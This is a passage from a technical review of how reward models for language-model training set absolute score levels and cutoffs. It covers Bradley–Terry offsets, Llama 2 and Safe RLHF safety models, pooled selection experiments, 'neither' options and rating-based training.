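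$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Spread of offsets (*s*) | Responses on the correct side of the cutoff | Mixed pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 92% |
| 1 | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 67% | 92% |
| 3 | 62% | 92% |

The usual accuracy test covers only the last column, so a reward model can pass it easily and still be nearly useless with a cutoff.

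*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry scores make it difficult to set a reliable acceptance threshold. It instead derives a rating from 1 to 9 from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits. After training on preference labels alone, the model generally rated 100 responses that experts had picked as good above 5, and 100 that they had picked as bad below 5. Presumably the language model already associated high digits with good answers, which roughly anchored the scale. But these were clear cases, and a cutoff also has to work on mediocre answers.

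### Llama 2's cutoff for unsafe answers

Touvron and colleagues used a score cutoff when training Llama 2. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used the sigmoid to convert the safety score to a number between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a response was its safety score if that score was below 0.15 or if the prompt was tagged as one that might draw an unsafe answer. Otherwise, the reward was its helpfulness score. A value of 0.15 corresponds to a score of −1.73 before the sigmoid, so the rule depended on the absolute level of the safety score.

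On the safety test set, 89% of the responses below this cutoff were unsafe (precision), and 55% of all unsafe responses were below it (recall). The tags made up for some of the unsafe responses that the cutoff missed, since a tagged prompt always used the safety score. But an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could score above the cutoff and earn a reward for being helpful.

The cutoff's precision would be lower in ordinary use, where unsafe responses are rarer. If 44% of the test responses were unsafe, as in the safety data as a whole, the cutoff wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe ones. If only 5% of responses were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 35%.

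The safety model had also learned from more than comparisons. Touvron and colleagues added a second loss that used the label saying whether each response was safe. To measure its effect, they trained the model with and without this loss and compared the results at a cutoff of 0.5, which is a score of 0 on the original scale:

| | Comparisons only | With safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safe over unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
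| Accuracy on safe over safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy on unsafe over unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe responses below the cutoff | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The labels improved the ranking by at most 1.3 percentage points but raised recall by 17.4. We would expect this if they mainly changed the score levels. However, the comparison leaves out how many *safe* responses fell below the cutoff. Subtracting 1 from all the plain Bradley–Terry model's scores would also have raised recall, but it would have rejected more safe responses. We would need to compare the two models' recall when both reject the same share of safe responses to know whether the labels helped the model separate safe from unsafe.

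The recall figures mostly reflect responses from both-bad pairs, in which both responses are unsafe. If the test set had the same mix of pairs as the whole safety dataset, about 80% of its unsafe responses came from these pairs. That mix reproduces the reported average accuracies to within 0.2 points. Even if the plain model caught every unsafe response in the mixed pairs, it would have had to catch at least 66% of those in both-bad pairs to reach 73.0% recall overall. So the model gave most of these responses low scores without any safety labels, though again we don't know how many safe responses also got low scores.

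The precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.55 probably describe the model with safety labels, because the final safety model's average accuracy of 64.5% matches that version, not the plain one (63.7%). They are therefore weak evidence of how well a cutoff works for a model trained on comparisons alone.

### Do Llama 2's scores track quality?

Touvron and colleagues were more optimistic about their scores in general. They asked three annotators to rate answers to a set of test prompts on a seven-point scale, then plotted the average reward model score at each rating. The scores were "well calibrated" with the ratings for both helpfulness and safety. They concluded that a reward model can grade single responses even though its training loss only compares pairs.

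The ratings suggest that the score level carries information, but an average can hide a lot of overlap between acceptable and unacceptable responses. In the calculation above, acceptable responses score 2 points higher on average even when *s* is 3 and the cutoff gets 38% of responses wrong. Random offsets cancel in an average over many prompts, but they still affect the score of the single response that a chatbot is about to show. For the safety model, the agreement may also come partly from the safety labels.

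In the same work, Touvron and colleagues used the level of the scores to compare prompts. The median and maximum scores of sampled answers fell over successive batches of prompts, which they took to mean that the prompts were getting harder. That is plausible, since they had asked annotators to write harder prompts over time. But the average comparison also grew from 547 tokens (pieces of words) in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Released reward models tend to give lower scores to responses to longer prompts, so length might explain part of the fall.

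Even when a histogram of scores shows two clusters, a cutoff between them may not separate acceptable from unacceptable responses. Touvron and colleagues tried a version of the loss that requires the chosen response to win by a margin, up to 3 points when annotators called it "significantly better". Larger margins split the scores more clearly into two clusters, but the margin pushes chosen responses away from rejected ones whether or not the chosen ones are acceptable. If C and D are both unacceptable and an annotator finds C "significantly better", the margin drives C towards the upper cluster as strongly as it would a correct answer.

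### Selecting from a pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed a protocol, Poolwise, to test how well a reward model selects responses across prompts. It pools responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed percentage of them with the highest scores, and reports the average human rating of those kept. It separately reports how accurately the model ranks responses to the same prompt, so that good ranking can't offset poor selection.

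Their main pool contained 1,512 HelpSteer responses, four for each of 378 prompts, with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Keeping 454 of them (30%) at random gives an average rating of 2.83, and keeping the 454 highest-rated gives 3.73. Selecting the same number with each of the six released reward models whose score levels they analysed gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33, or about 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection. The three models trained on ratings did slightly better (3.28 to 3.33) than the three trained on pairs (3.20 to 3.27), but the training data for two of the rating-trained models included HelpSteer ratings.

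Most of the shortfall came from keeping too many responses to some prompts and too few to others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated how each model would have done if it had kept its own ranking within each prompt but used the human ratings to decide how many responses to take from each. The average rating would have risen by 0.36 to 0.48 points, though part of that gain is unattainable because it comes from fitting the errors of the single person who rated each response. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only 0.035 to 0.055 points.

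They then tested whether teaching a model the right level improves selection. If a prompt has *n* responses with scores *r<sub>j</sub>*, ratings *h<sub>j</sub>* and errors *e<sub>j</sub>* = *r<sub>j</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

The first part depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding the same offset to all of them doesn't change it. The second pulls the prompt's average score towards its average rating. One version of the training used both parts, another replaced each prompt's average rating with that of a random other prompt, and a third left out the second part. If raters gave C a 1 and D a 0, the first version would pull their average score towards 0.5, the second version would pull it towards an unrelated number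 such as 3.5, and the third wouldn't constrain it.

The three versions started from the same language model and used the same data, settings and number of updates. The first experiment used the HelpSteer2 pairs from the earlier comparison of losses, in which the version with correct averages was the rating-trained model. These are the results on the HelpSteer pool for the three versions and the Bradley–Terry model, at 1.7 billion parameters:

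| Training | Average rating of kept responses | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 3.222 | 68.1% |
| Averages from other prompts | 3.144 | 66.4% |
| No averages | 3.162 | 65.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 3.042 | 66.8% |

The model with correct averages selected responses rated 0.180 points higher than those the Bradley–Terry model selected (95% interval 0.124 to 0.244), although their accuracies within prompts were similar. When the models instead picked the best of the four responses to each prompt, the difference was only 0.016 points, and the interval included zero. The Bradley–Terry model was nearly as good at choosing among answers to one prompt but considerably worse at comparing answers to different prompts.

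The missing averages explain only 0.060 of the 0.180 shortfall, because the model trained without averages also had no information about the level and was only 0.060 behind. The other 0.120 must come from other differences between that model and the Bradley–Terry model. That model learned the size of the rating gap, while Bradley–Terry training used only which response people preferred, but this can't be the main explanation because a Bradley–Terry version with the rating gap as a margin reached just 3.072. The two models also had different learning rates and batch sizes, which had changed the spread of score levels between prompts in the earlier comparison.

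A second experiment used HelpSteer itself, where each training prompt has four rated responses. It covered 5,239 training prompts and 1,123 test prompts but had no Bradley–Terry model:

| Training | Kept rating, 0.6B | Accuracy, 0.6B | Kept rating, 1.7B | Accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 3.297 | 73.4% | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| Averages from other prompts | 3.175 | 73.7% | 3.234 | 74.7% |
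| No averages | 3.202 | 74.2% | 3.226 | 76.1% |

At both sizes, the model without averages was the most accurate within prompts, but the responses it selected were rated about 0.1 points lower than those selected by the model with correct averages. They were rated lower with all five random seeds. A developer who used the standard accuracy test to choose between the two models would pick the worse one for filtering data. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without averages achieved 39% of the possible improvement over random selection, compared with 52% for the model with correct averages.

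### What happens when the level is removed

If prompt offsets were mostly noise, subtracting each prompt's level should help. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with reference centering. For each HelpSteer prompt they sampled twelve new responses from two small language models, scored them, and subtracted their average from the scores of the original four. This leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. It made the selection worse for all six reward models:

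| Reward model | Kept rating before | Change after centering | Kept responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

The first three models learned from pairs, so the absolute level of a score carries useful information even in models whose training loss doesn't constrain it. How much selection worsened depended somewhat on which language models wrote the reference responses, but it worsened at every share tested between 10% and 70%.

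The opening example shows why. The first model gives C a score of −1 and G a score of 1. Suppose that the reference answers to the appeal question are even worse than C and average −1.6, while those to the library question are good and average 1.5. Centering subtracts these averages, leaving C with 0.6 and G with −0.5. The wrong answer, C, now outscores the correct one, G, because C was measured against worse reference answers.

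Centering had a similar effect on HelpSteer. Among the 454 responses kept, it reduced the number from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses by 29 to 102, and increased the number from the third with the worst-rated responses by 28 to 91. The newly kept responses had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced.

Ratings are a matter of degree, but another test, IFEval, had a clear pass or fail. It has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sampled six responses to each prompt. All six passed on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54, so the choice of response made no difference on half of the prompts. Any two responses to one of the 54 would be a both-bad pair by this standard. A good pooled selection should take few responses from these prompts and many from the 218, which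 it can do only by using the score level. Centering lowered the share of kept responses that passed by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points for the six models. In a third test, on news summaries, centering lowered the share of important facts in the selected summaries for five of the six.

The levels are better than nothing, but none of this shows that they are accurate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried a compromise that gives separate weights to the prompt's level and to the difference between the response's score and that level. They fitted the weights on half of the HelpSteer prompts and tested them on the other half. The average rating changed by −0.011 to +0.018 points, so there was no clear gain over the raw scores.

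### Moving a cutoff to new prompts

Pooled selection needs only the order of the scores, whereas a cutoff has to stay valid for new prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff for each of the six models that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. The same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% of the responses in the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the models and 32% to 33% for the sixth, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

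Accepting a higher share of responses isn't a failure by itself, because a cutoff should accept more responses if more of them are good. The accepted responses had almost the same average rating in the half used to set the cutoff (3.17 to 3.38) as on HelpSteer2 (3.19 to 3.39). But the share of accepted responses rated below 2 rose for every model, from 0.4–3.1% in that half to 3.4–8.5% on HelpSteer2. For the pair-trained Tulu-3-8B-RM, it rose from 0.4% to 6.7% with one of the two cutoffs. The two datasets used different raters and rating procedures, so some of this increase could come from the ratings rather than the scores.

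For a chatbot that gives legal deadlines, the worst answers matter most. Someone who sets a cutoff using one set of questions and expects less than 1% of accepted answers to be bad could get several times that rate on another set. The average quality of the accepted answers would not reveal the increase.

None of these studies isolates both-bad pairs. Touvron and colleagues report how well the safety model ranked the responses in these pairs, but not how many of those responses scored below the cutoff. The Poolwise experiments didn't vary the share of both-bad pairs in the training data. An experiment that varies this share, like the one outlined earlier, could also compare how many unacceptable responses pass each model's cutoff when the cutoffs are set to let through the same share of good responses.

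### How developers filter data by score

Filtering responses by reward is common. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to sample responses, rank them with a reward model and train on the best, but it notes that there is little published guidance on which prompts to use or how to choose the reward model.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P.*, give an unusually full account. They wanted to remove bad prompts from a collection of about 190,000 real user requests, on the theory that a vague or confusing prompt produces answers that are poor and vary widely. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt and scored them with ArmoRM, then paired the best answer with the worst. A prompt stayed in only if it passed three cutoffs:

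- The worst answer's score had to be high enough, which depends on the prompt offset.
- The worst answer had to be long enough, which doesn't involve the score.
- The gap between the best and worst answers had to be small enough, and an offset can't change that gap.

Training Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining pairs improved results on three chat benchmarks by 8.7% to 9.9% compared with training on unfiltered prompts. A single cutoff across all prompts can evidently be part of a successful filter. But we can't infer that the first cutoff would work with a plain Bradley–Terry model, because ArmoRM learned from ratings, which anchor the level of its scores, and the gain comes from all three cutoffs together.

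Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, applied the method in *CoT-Self-Instruct* to prompts written by a language model, using a different reward model. They noticed that a single cutoff changed the mix of topics, because scores were distributed differently in each. They instead generated 32 prompts from each pair of examples on the same topic and kept only the one whose worst answer scored highest. This cancels any score bonus shared by a whole topic, but not offsets between the 32 prompts. It is unclear whether favouring certain topics was a mistake, since the answers on those topics may really have been better.

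Another approach is to give each dataset its own cutoff. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a model that evaluates other models' answers, describes filtering four datasets this way with ArmoRM. Trial training runs determined each cutoff and whether to use the filtered data at all, so the approach tests whether filtering helps. The effects differed between datasets, which fits the results on moving cutoffs. A single cutoff per dataset still doesn't account for differences between prompts in that dataset.

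*LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps synthetic reasoning examples if their reward is above zero. For a plain Bradley–Terry model, a cutoff of zero would be arbitrary. The pipeline also scored each example under two prompts, one with worked demonstrations and one without, and built separate datasets from the two scores and their average. An example could therefore pass under one prompt and fail under the other, even though its reasoning was the same.

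It is less clear how much a model gains from training on better-selected data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training pairs with raw scores and again with centered scores. The two selections shared fewer than half of their pairs, but two judge models rated the chatbots trained on them equally good. This is weak evidence that the choice of score doesn't matter, because the training had almost no measurable effect. Both chatbots won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from. The judges were also unreliable, often changing their verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed.

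Developers can avoid the offset by filtering on the gap between two responses' scores. *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset, keeps a pair only if language models rate the chosen response at least 2 points higher than the rejected one. In a trial with 1,000 prompts, results improved as this minimum rose to 2 and declined above that. But the gap doesn't show whether both responses are unacceptable. If the wrong deadline of 35 days scores 3 and the claim that there is no deadline scores 1, the pair stays in the data.

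Recognising a pair of two unacceptable responses takes an absolute rating. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes using a judge model to rate each answer from 1 to 5 and keeping only those rated 4 or higher. In *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, a judge model rates both responses in a pair, and the pair is kept only if the chosen response clears the cutoff and the rejected one falls below it. This keeps mixed pairs and removes those in which both responses are unacceptable. A over C would pass and C over D would not, if the judge applies the correct 28-day deadline.

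## How can "neither answer is acceptable" be built into training?

Besides comparing C and D, annotators have to record that both are unacceptable, and the loss needs a term that uses this judgement. Safety datasets are a natural place to start because they often label each response as safe or unsafe.

### A virtual response at zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a cost model, which is a reward model turned upside down so that more harmful responses score higher. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. With the sign reversed, so that higher scores are better again, the loss for one pair is

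$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)-\log\sigma(s_c\,r_c)-\log\sigma(s_r\,r_r)$$

where *r<sub>c</sub>* and *r<sub>r</sub>* are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and *s* is +1 for an acceptable response and −1 for an unacceptable one. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The other two terms are also Bradley–Terry losses, but they compare each response with a virtual response on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. The virtual response has a score of zero, and nobody has to write it because the loss uses only its score. An acceptable response should beat it, which has probability σ(*r* − 0) = σ(*r*), and an unacceptable response should lose to it, which has probability σ(0 − *r*) = σ(−*r*). If *s* is 1 for an acceptable response and −1 for an unacceptable one, both probabilities can be written as σ(*s r*). Taking the negative logarithm for each response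 gives the two extra terms.

In the graph of comparisons, a line now connects each labelled response to the virtual response, which is the same point for every prompt. A dataset of 50,000 disconnected pairs therefore becomes one connected graph. Because the virtual response always scores zero, the scores have no free constant left.

Take the two reward models that scored C and D at −4 and −5, and at 6 and 5. One update with a step size of 1 changes the scores as follows if annotators prefer C and label both answers unacceptable:

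| Response and starting score | Change from the comparison alone | Change with the labels added |
|---|---|---|
| C at −4 | +0.27 | +0.25 |
| D at −5 | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| C at 6 | +0.27 | −0.73 |
| D at 5 | −0.27 | −1.26 |

The labels barely affect the first model, which already scores both answers well below zero, but they pull both of the second model's scores down. The gap between C and D widens by about 0.53 in each model, so their order doesn't change. For F and G, the two correct answers about the library, the labels would push the scores up. The centering penalty gave C and F the same score, but these labels push them to opposite sides of zero.

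Like a single comparison, a single label pushes a score up or down but doesn't determine how far. Finite scores come from disagreement or from similar responses with different labels. If 10% of people would accept C, the label term alone gives C a score of log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. A score of zero means people would split evenly over whether the response is acceptable.

The formula assumes that people use one scale for both labels and comparisons, which may not be true. Suppose that 10% of people accept C and 10% accept D, since both deadlines are false, but 73% prefer C. Fitting only the labels would give the two responses equal scores, while fitting only the comparisons would give a gap of 1. If each response has as many labels as there are comparisons, the best fit to both is −1.85 for C and −2.68 for D. These scores predict that 14% accept C, 6% accept D and 70% prefer C. The distortion is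 mild, and both scores stay well below zero.

Dai and colleagues went through three rounds of collecting data and training, and tested the cost model in each:

| Data | Pairs ranked correctly | Responses classified correctly as safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Second round | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Third round | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| All rounds combined | 70.4% | 85.8% |

Classification may have become harder in the second round because researchers began adding prompts that had broken the model's safeguards. The table doesn't show what the labels contributed, since every cost model in it used them.

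Llama 2's safety reward model also adds a classification term for each response's safety label to the pairwise loss. If that term is the usual cross-entropy on the sigmoid of the score, it is identical to the sign terms above. Adding it greatly raised the share of unsafe responses that scored below a cutoff but barely changed the ranking. Llama 2 applied a fixed cutoff to each response's score, whereas Dai and colleagues constrained the average cost of the chatbot's responses to stay below a limit during reinforcement learning. A multiplier on the safety objective rises while the average is above the limit and falls once it is below.

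That adjustment requires a meaningful zero. Without one, the developer has to choose a fixed weight for safety. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and found that none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjusted weight did. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, although the new prompts and repeated training also contributed.

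### Why not just train a classifier?

Dai and colleagues tested whether the comparisons are still needed if the labels set the level. They used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost in reinforcement learning. The chatbot became more harmless, but by much less than with the cost model trained on both labels and comparisons.

One possible reason is that a classifier has the same target, "unacceptable", for both C and D. Once it confidently assigns that label to each, training gives it no reason to score C higher. If a chatbot produces only such answers, the classifier can't guide it towards the less harmful ones. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about current safety classifiers, whose probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

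Their own model trains on classification and pairwise comparisons together. On preference pairs from the Safe RLHF data, it identified the safer response 76.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% for LlamaGuard-3 and 59.0% for ShieldGemma, two widely used classifiers. The comparison favours the new model because it had trained on other pairs from the same dataset.

Jiang and colleagues also used the models as rewards for training a chatbot under five content policies. With one of the two training methods they tried, the chatbot trained with their reward model was both safer and more helpful under every policy than the one trained with LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard's results for two of the policies are identical to the last digit, which may be a copying error. The reward models differ in their training data as well as their losses, so the result is only moderate evidence for joint training.

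### Letting annotators reject both

Labelling every response separately takes extra work. An outside option needs only one more button: the annotator picks C, D or "neither".

Rho and Lee derive the loss from a standard model of choice in economics. Each option has a fixed value to the annotator plus some random noise, and the annotator picks the option with the highest total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to its fixed value. Write *u<sub>i</sub>* for the value of response *i* and *b*(*x*) for the value of rejecting everything, which is the bar that a response to prompt *x* has to clear. Dividing the numerator and denominator by *e*<sup>*b*(*x*)</sup> gives

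$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{b(x)}+\sum_j e^{u_j}}=\frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j}},\qquad r_i=u_i-b(x)$$

The 1 in the denominator is *e*<sup>0</sup>, the contribution of "neither" with its score of zero. When an annotator chooses "neither", the loss is

$$-\log P(\text{neither})=\log\big(1+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}\big)$$

When the annotator picks "neither", the derivative of the loss with respect to each score equals the probability the model assigned to that response. If C and D both score 1, that probability is *e*/(1 + 2*e*) = 0.42, so training lowers both scores by 0.42 times the step size. If the annotator picks C instead, C rises by 0.58 and D falls by 0.42 times the step size. The average rises because choosing C over "neither" is evidence that C is good enough. In the plain Bradley–Terry loss, the two changes are always equal and opposite, so the average stays the same.

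Training on a "neither" choice also distinguishes the two reward models that had the same pairwise loss. With scores of −4 and −5, the loss on a "neither" choice is 0.025 and the scores hardly move. With scores of 6 and 5, the loss is 6.3, and the scores of C and D fall by 0.73 and 0.27 times the step size.

Repeated choices fully determine the level of the scores, because a response's score is the log of how often people choose it relative to "neither". Suppose 100 annotators see C and D, and 70 choose "neither", 20 choose C and 10 choose D. C then scores log(20/70) = −1.25 and D scores log(10/70) = −1.95. Adding the same nonzero constant to both scores would change the predictions.

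A "neither" choice does lose something, since it doesn't show which answer was less bad. It even shrinks the gap, because the higher-scoring response gets the larger push down. A developer could ask a follow-up question about which answer is less bad. The standard extension of this choice model to rankings then gives the order "neither, C, D" the probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

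The second factor is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that C beats D. If C scores 6 and D scores 5, this loss lowers C's score by 0.46 and D's by 0.54, which widens the gap between them. Annotators would then have to give two answers for each both-bad pair instead of one.

How reliably people would use the option is unclear, because a program simulated the annotators in Rho and Lee's experiment.

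### When the choices aren't independent

The formula implies that the odds between C and D stay the same whether or not "neither" is available. In the example above, 20 people chose C and 10 chose D, so a forced choice should also favour C by two to one. But perhaps the 70 who chose "neither" were the ones who knew the rule. If 90% of them would pick C when forced, C would win 83 to 17, and the gap would be 1.59 instead of 0.69.

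Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose half of all annotators would reject an answer of "35 days" when they see it alone, which puts its score at zero. If they instead see two differently worded answers that both say 35 days, the formula predicts that only a third will choose "neither", because either response could win. In reality, someone who rejects the date will reject both versions, so the share stays at half. To fit that, training has to lower both scores to −0.69, simply because each answer was compared with another that gives the same wrong date.

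Rho and Lee consider the independence assumption a tolerable approximation for a fixed prompt, but recommend a richer noise model when the options are correlated. Pairs of unacceptable responses may often need that richer model, since a chatbot that gets a deadline wrong once can easily repeat the error in its second answer. Labeling each response separately as acceptable or unacceptable largely avoids this problem, because each response is judged on its own.

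### What moves the zero

The bar *b*(*x*) can differ between prompts, which Rho and Lee regard as a strength. For example, people tolerate small errors in a poem that they wouldn't tolerate in a legal deadline. The model learns only how far each response is above or below the bar, not the bar itself, so a single cutoff at zero applies each prompt's own standard.

The wording of the option also affects which responses the model learns to treat as acceptable. HelpSteer2-Preference reserved "Neither response is valid" for egregious failures, so a model trained on those votes would give a positive score to many answers that a lawyer would refuse to send.

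Rebalancing the data moves the zero too. Suppose "neither" accounts for half of all choices and each of the two responses for a quarter, and a developer discards some "neither" choices until all three options have a third. Rho and Lee use a result that Manski and Lerman published in 1977 to show that the score of response *i* changes by

$$\log\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)}-\log\frac{H(0)}{Q(0)}$$

where *Q* is an option's share of the original choices, *H* is its share after rebalancing, and option 0 is "neither". In this case every score rises by log(4/3) − log(2/3) = 0.69. A response that people reject twice as often as they choose it would then score zero and sit right at the cutoff. A developer who knows both sets of shares can subtract the bias. But if the developer discards every "neither" choice and keeps the same loss, the scores rise without limit, because "neither" never wins.

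Standards also change over time. Chatbot Arena's voters became harder to satisfy, and in a year both-bad votes on unchanged pairs of models rose enough to lower the scores of identical answers by about 0.5. A reward model trained on votes from several years therefore has a zero point that averages the standards of those years.

The reward model of Jiang and colleagues reads a written policy along with the conversation, so the standard for an acceptable response is part of its input. Part of its training compares how it scores the same response under stricter and more lenient versions of a rule. In a test on responses that each broke exactly one category of a policy, the model marked 84.3% unsafe under the original policy. Replacing the relevant rule with one that expressly allowed the content lowered this share by 70.8 percentage points. Deleting the rule lowered it by only 12.5 points, so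 when the policy didn't address the content, the model mostly applied the standard it had learned in training.

### Rating each answer

Annotators can also grade every response on a fixed scale, which gives the model a target for each score. Training a model to match those grades is called regression. If annotators give C a 1 and D a 0, regression pulls the model's scores to 1 and 0, whether they start at −4 and −5 or at 6 and 5.

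Wang and colleagues made HelpSteer2-Preference partly to compare this approach with Bradley–Terry training on equal terms. For the same prompts and responses, annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, then stated which they preferred and how strongly. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons:

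| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin for strong preferences | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley–Terry with a margin | 93.0% |
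| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on comparisons are 0.3 points apart, so training on ratings doesn't seem to make ranking worse. Training on both gave the best result, and extrapolating the weights further in the direction they moved during the second stage raised it to 94.1%. But RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt, so none of these figures measure the score level.

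The combined model seems to have lost that level. It started from a regression model whose scores were typically between 0 and 4, but its final scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. Its second stage used only comparisons, which let the level drift, and the extrapolation may have stretched the range further. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering data with an absolute cutoff, and Bradley–Terry models only for filtering by relative score. A developer who wants both accurate ranking and a stable level should probably keep the absolute labels in the loss throughout, as Dai and colleagues did.

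### Grades without equal steps

Regression treats the step from grade 0 to grade 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. That assumption is doubtful if the first step separates two useless answers and the second separates a good answer from an excellent one. Ordinal methods use only the order of the grades.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a reward model to give each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Training maximises the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. Preference labels alone again leave the overall level of the ratings undetermined, since 9 for C and 8 for D fit as well as 2 and 1. The paper therefore adds a quality label to each response: bad (1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). If C and D are both labelled bad, training counts only the probability on ratings 1 to 3. The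 best fit then puts C at 3 and D at 1 or 2, so C wins the comparison but is still rated bad.

For general data, GPT-4o scored each response on several criteria, and the average score determined its quality label. The researchers then checked mathematics and coding answers and relabelled incorrect ones as bad. At 32 billion parameters, the quality labels raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers attribute the drop to noisy labels on tasks whose answers could not be checked.

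Better labels did help. For role-play conversations, six experts assigned the quality labels, and a label counted only if at least two agreed. In the role-play test, about 69% of responses were bad, and the measure closest to the concern about both-bad pairs is how often the top-scoring response was *not* bad:

| Training (7 billion parameters, role-play and general data) | Top-scoring response not bad |
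|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 54.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, pairs weighted by the difference in quality label | 55.7% |
| Ordinal ratings from preferences only | 56.1% |
| Ordinal ratings with quality labels | 59.3% |

The weighted Bradley–Terry model also used the quality labels, but only to set the weight of each pair. C over D and F over G would get the same weight, because the two responses in each pair have the same label. Anchoring the ratings gave a modest improvement, and the best model still picked a bad response 41% of the time, although some prompts may have had no better one.

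In the same study, a 32-billion-parameter classifier that simply sorted responses into good, normal and bad averaged 54.3% on four benchmarks. Using the class probabilities to compute an average rating raised that to 70.6%, and the full method reached 73.9%. So most of the classifier's deficit came from its coarse output, which can't rank two responses in the same class.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses ordinal regression, but applies it to the strength of a preference. The model compares the difference between two responses' scores with learned thresholds that separate "slightly better" from "significantly better". This makes good use of graded comparisons and predicts the strength to within one grade about 85% of the time. But it doesn't provide an anchor, because a prompt offset cancels in the difference. "C is significantly better than D" fits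 scores of −4 and −7 as well as 7 and 4.

### Labels from users' reactions

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses users' reactions instead of hired annotators. The researchers take conversations from WildChat, a large public collection, and infer from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous answer. A language model sorts these reactions into explicit rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4), and the researchers discard most of the unclear cases. The resulting dataset has about 186,000 labelled responses and no comparisons.

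The reward model predicts three probabilities for each response: that its grade *g* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Each is an ordinary yes-or-no prediction, and the final score is

$$R=1+P(g>1)+P(g>2)+P(g>3)$$

If a user replies to C with "No, it's 28 days", C gets grade 2. Training then pushes the first probability towards 1 and the other two towards 0, which moves C's score towards 2 regardless of the other answers to the prompt.

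But a user who asks about a deadline usually doesn't know it. Someone who believes C may well reply "Thanks!", which would give a wrong answer the top grade. User reactions should be better at identifying visible failures, such as broken code, than plausible falsehoods.

To test whether scores are comparable across prompts, Peng and colleagues measured how often a well-received response outscored a badly received one, regardless of prompt, among 948 held-out responses. Their model clearly outperformed several conventional reward models trained on pairs. But the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, so the result partly shows that the model learned to predict this particular kind of reaction.

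Its results on ordinary ranking tests were uneven. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, while a Skywork model of the same size trained on pairs scored 93.1%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7% and the Skywork model scored 49.3%. Users evidently complain about polished answers when they can see the answers are wrong.

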